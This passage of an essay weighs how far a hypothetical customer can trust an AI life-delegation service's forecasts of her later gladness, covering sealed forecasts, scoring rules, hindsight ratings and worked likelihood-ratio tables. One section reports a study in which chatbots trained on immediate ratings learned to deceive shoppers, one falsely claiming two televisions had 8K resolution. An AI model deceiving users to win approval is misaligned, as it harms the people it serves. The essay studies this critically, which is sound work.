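The company can measure the difference by telling a random half of its customers their forecasts and comparing them with the rest. Suppose 76 per cent of the people who heard "70 per cent" end up glad. The company still couldn't just tell Mara 76, because that is the result for people who heard 70, and nobody has tested what hearing 76 does. The sealed figure of 70 is probably better for her decision, because it estimates how likely she is to be glad she delegated without the forecast encouraging her. She can use the 6-point gap to judge how much to distrust her own gladness later.

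The company would need to randomise twice. To learn how forecasts affect sign-ups, it could seal a random selection of applicants' forecasts before they decide whether to join. The customers who join from the two groups may then differ, because a favourable forecast persuades doubtful people to join. To learn how forecasts affect how glad customers are that they joined, the company should therefore take the people who joined with their forecasts still sealed and randomly choose which of them see their forecasts.

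*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) finds that an effect can be impossible to detect in tests of this type when there are too few people. By the standard formula, the company would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in gladness from 70 to 75 per cent. It would need only about 60 in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 90 per cent. Opposite reactions can cancel out, so the company would also have to test different types of customer separately, which takes more people.

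Sealing also burdens people, because the method can score a forecast only if somebody lives the delegated life without reading it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which answers go unread only inside the system's planning model. No real user would have to go without a forecast, but Mara would have no record of real unread forecasts to check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Mara could use a version of this to avoid anchoring. If she thinks regret would be twice as bad as gladness would be good, she only needs to know whether her chance of gladness is above two-thirds. Her sister could open the envelope and tell her yes or no. A "yes" might still encourage her, but she would have no figure to repeat to herself five years later.

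### Scoring over years

Since some customers will hear their forecasts, the company needs a way to score those too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as you like to a self-consistent one, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rewards become extremely uneven. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule that works this well has a similar problem. With three possible outcomes, such as glad, sorry and indifferent, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

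Boeken and colleagues have a more practical suggestion, which is to score the gap between the forecast and what happened, after removing the part due to chance. If *n* people hear a forecast of *p* and a share *s* of them are glad, the score is

(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1),

and lower is better. If 100 people hear 90 per cent and 82 are glad, this comes to 0.0064 − 0.0015 = 0.0049. A forecaster whose figures match the real chances scores zero on average, whether those chances are 90 or 20 per cent. Making customers' feelings more predictable therefore gains nothing. Making them glad gains nothing either.

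As with calibration, a forecaster could score perfectly by forecasting the overall rate for everyone. The outsider should therefore choose groups of customers beforehand and check the forecasts within each group. Perdomo defines a form of calibration that requires forecasts to pass a collection of such checks, even when the forecasts affect the outcomes.

By the time a model has a five-year record, the company has probably replaced it. The outsider could test the new model on the old customers' application forms, but only if the model hasn't already seen how things went for them. The customers may have changed as well. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model can learn about an app's potential users from its existing ones when both groups react to the model's predictions. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions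 come true among existing users and fail in the wider population. Mara belongs to the wider population, so she should want the record to include people who joined after the company trained the model.

### Asking when the service is off

Waiting before asking people what they think can make a large difference. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on simulated customers' ratings. When the customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did. In the alternative method, the customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot.

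The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person needed an item that met a particular requirement and later learned whether the one they bought did.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
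| Benefit to the shopper, where 1 is best and −1 worst | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. Mara's opinion of the service may be just as uninformative on the day she signs up, or after a pleasant first month.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the shopper wants 8K from start to finish, whereas a service that runs Mara's life for five years can change the standard she judges it by. Steering would then inflate her approval in hindsight too. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term effects. To simulate Mara's hindsight, the company would need to predict how five years of delegation would change her, which is the problem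 it started with.

Real hindsight is better evidence if it comes after a six-month break from the service, when habit has less influence and the flattering monthly reports have stopped. The interviewer could also show Mara a full list of the service's decisions and their results. But the break would be hard on customers who depended on the service, and those who refused to take the break might differ from those who agreed.

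### Weighing the forecast

The checks matter to Mara because they change the likelihood ratio. Suppose she starts with even odds that she would approve in her unshaped judgement, and that the forecast is evidence about that judgement only because it is evidence about her later approval. Four rates then determine how much a favourable forecast should change her odds. The figures below are invented, as nobody has measured these rates for delegation.

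| | Independent forecaster, no steering | Interested forecaster who also runs the life |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecasts among people who will approve | 80% | 95% |
| Favourable forecasts among people who won't | 20% | 75% |
| Later approval among people the life suits | 90% | 95% |
| Later approval among people it doesn't suit | 30% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| Mara's probability after a favourable forecast | 66% | 50.5% |

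Here the life "suits" someone if she would favour it in her unshaped judgement. Even without steering, some people will say they approve of the life when it doesn't suit them, perhaps out of politeness or habit.

With the independent forecaster, people the life suits get a favourable forecast with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and people it doesn't suit get one with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

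The likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.38, and Mara's probability is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.38), or about 66 per cent. She should delegate unless the harm of regret would be more than about twice the benefit of gladness. For the interested forecaster, the two probabilities are 0.94 and 0.92, so her estimate rises by half a percentage point. She should then decline if the harm of regret would be even slightly greater than the benefit of gladness.

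To see which rate matters most, start from the independent forecaster's figures and replace one at a time with the interested forecaster's.

| Rate changed | From | To | Mara's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecasts among people who will approve | 80% | 95% | 67% |
| Favourable forecasts among people who won't | 20% | 75% | 51% |
| Later approval among people the life suits | 90% | 95% | 67% |
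| Later approval among people it doesn't suit | 30% | 85% | 51% |

A favourable forecast is nearly worthless if the forecaster also predicts approval for people who won't approve of delegating their decisions to AI, or if the operator wins the approval of people whom delegating doesn't suit.

Mara is more likely to start from the company's figures and wonder what to fix. Making the forecaster honest, which cuts favourable forecasts among people who won't approve from 75 to 20 per cent, would alone raise her probability only from 50.5 to 52 per cent. Steering customers less, which cuts approval among people the life doesn't suit from 85 to 30 per cent, would alone raise it to 54 per cent, so steering matters slightly more on these figures. Doing both would raise it to 68 per cent, far more than the two separate gains combined.

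This calculation assumes that a forecast gives Mara evidence only by predicting later approval, which may underrate a good forecaster. If the forecaster could tell which customers would approve only because they had been steered, and gave those customers an unfavourable forecast, it would provide evidence that the calculation leaves out. To know that the forecaster could do this, Mara would need a track record based on interviews held with the service off.

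### If the company tells her not to

An unfavourable forecast from the company would change Mara's estimate more than a favourable one. On the same figures, the company gives unfavourable forecasts to 6 per cent of the people the life suits and 8 per cent of those it doesn't, so getting one would lower her probability that the life suits her from 50 to 43 per cent. But she has only a 7 per cent chance of getting one.

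This warning is weaker than the biased-adviser calculation suggested, because that calculation was about whether Mara would be glad and this one is about whether the life suits her. With heavy steering, 64 per cent of the people the company warned would still approve if they went ahead, so a forecast of disapproval is weak evidence of who is suited. If the same company didn't steer, and approval rates were 90 and 30 per cent, its warning would lower Mara's probability to 27 per cent, slightly below the 30 per cent she would reach after a warning from the independent forecaster, who warns people more readily.

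The company may also have its own reasons to turn Mara away. If she has an illness that would make her expensive to look after, it could be using an unfavourable forecast to refuse her politely. She should ask whether it would still take her as a customer. If it would gladly do so but predicts that she will regret it, she has better reason to believe the forecast.

### What Mara can do herself

Mara can do some of this on her own, though she can't seal other people's forecasts or wait five years for a record. Before she opens any forecast, she can spend an evening writing down what she cares about now, what would count as the service going well, and how heavily she weighs regret against gladness. Her sister can keep a copy where the service can't edit it.

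She can then ask the company for a forecast of each life, and for the two rates that matter most: how often it gave favourable forecasts to people who later disapproved, and what share of approving customers changed their minds after a break. If the company has never measured these rates, she should treat its forecast as close to worthless. She could also pay an adviser a flat fee, whether or not she delegates, and talk to former customers who have been without the service for at least six months.

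If she goes ahead, she can arrange for the service to stop after a year unless she restarts it, and take a month off before deciding whether to do so. During that month, her sister could read her the old list and ask how each item went, with the bank statements and medical letters on the table. The outsider would want a longer break, but a month off is much easier to take after one year than after five, when she would have more to relearn.
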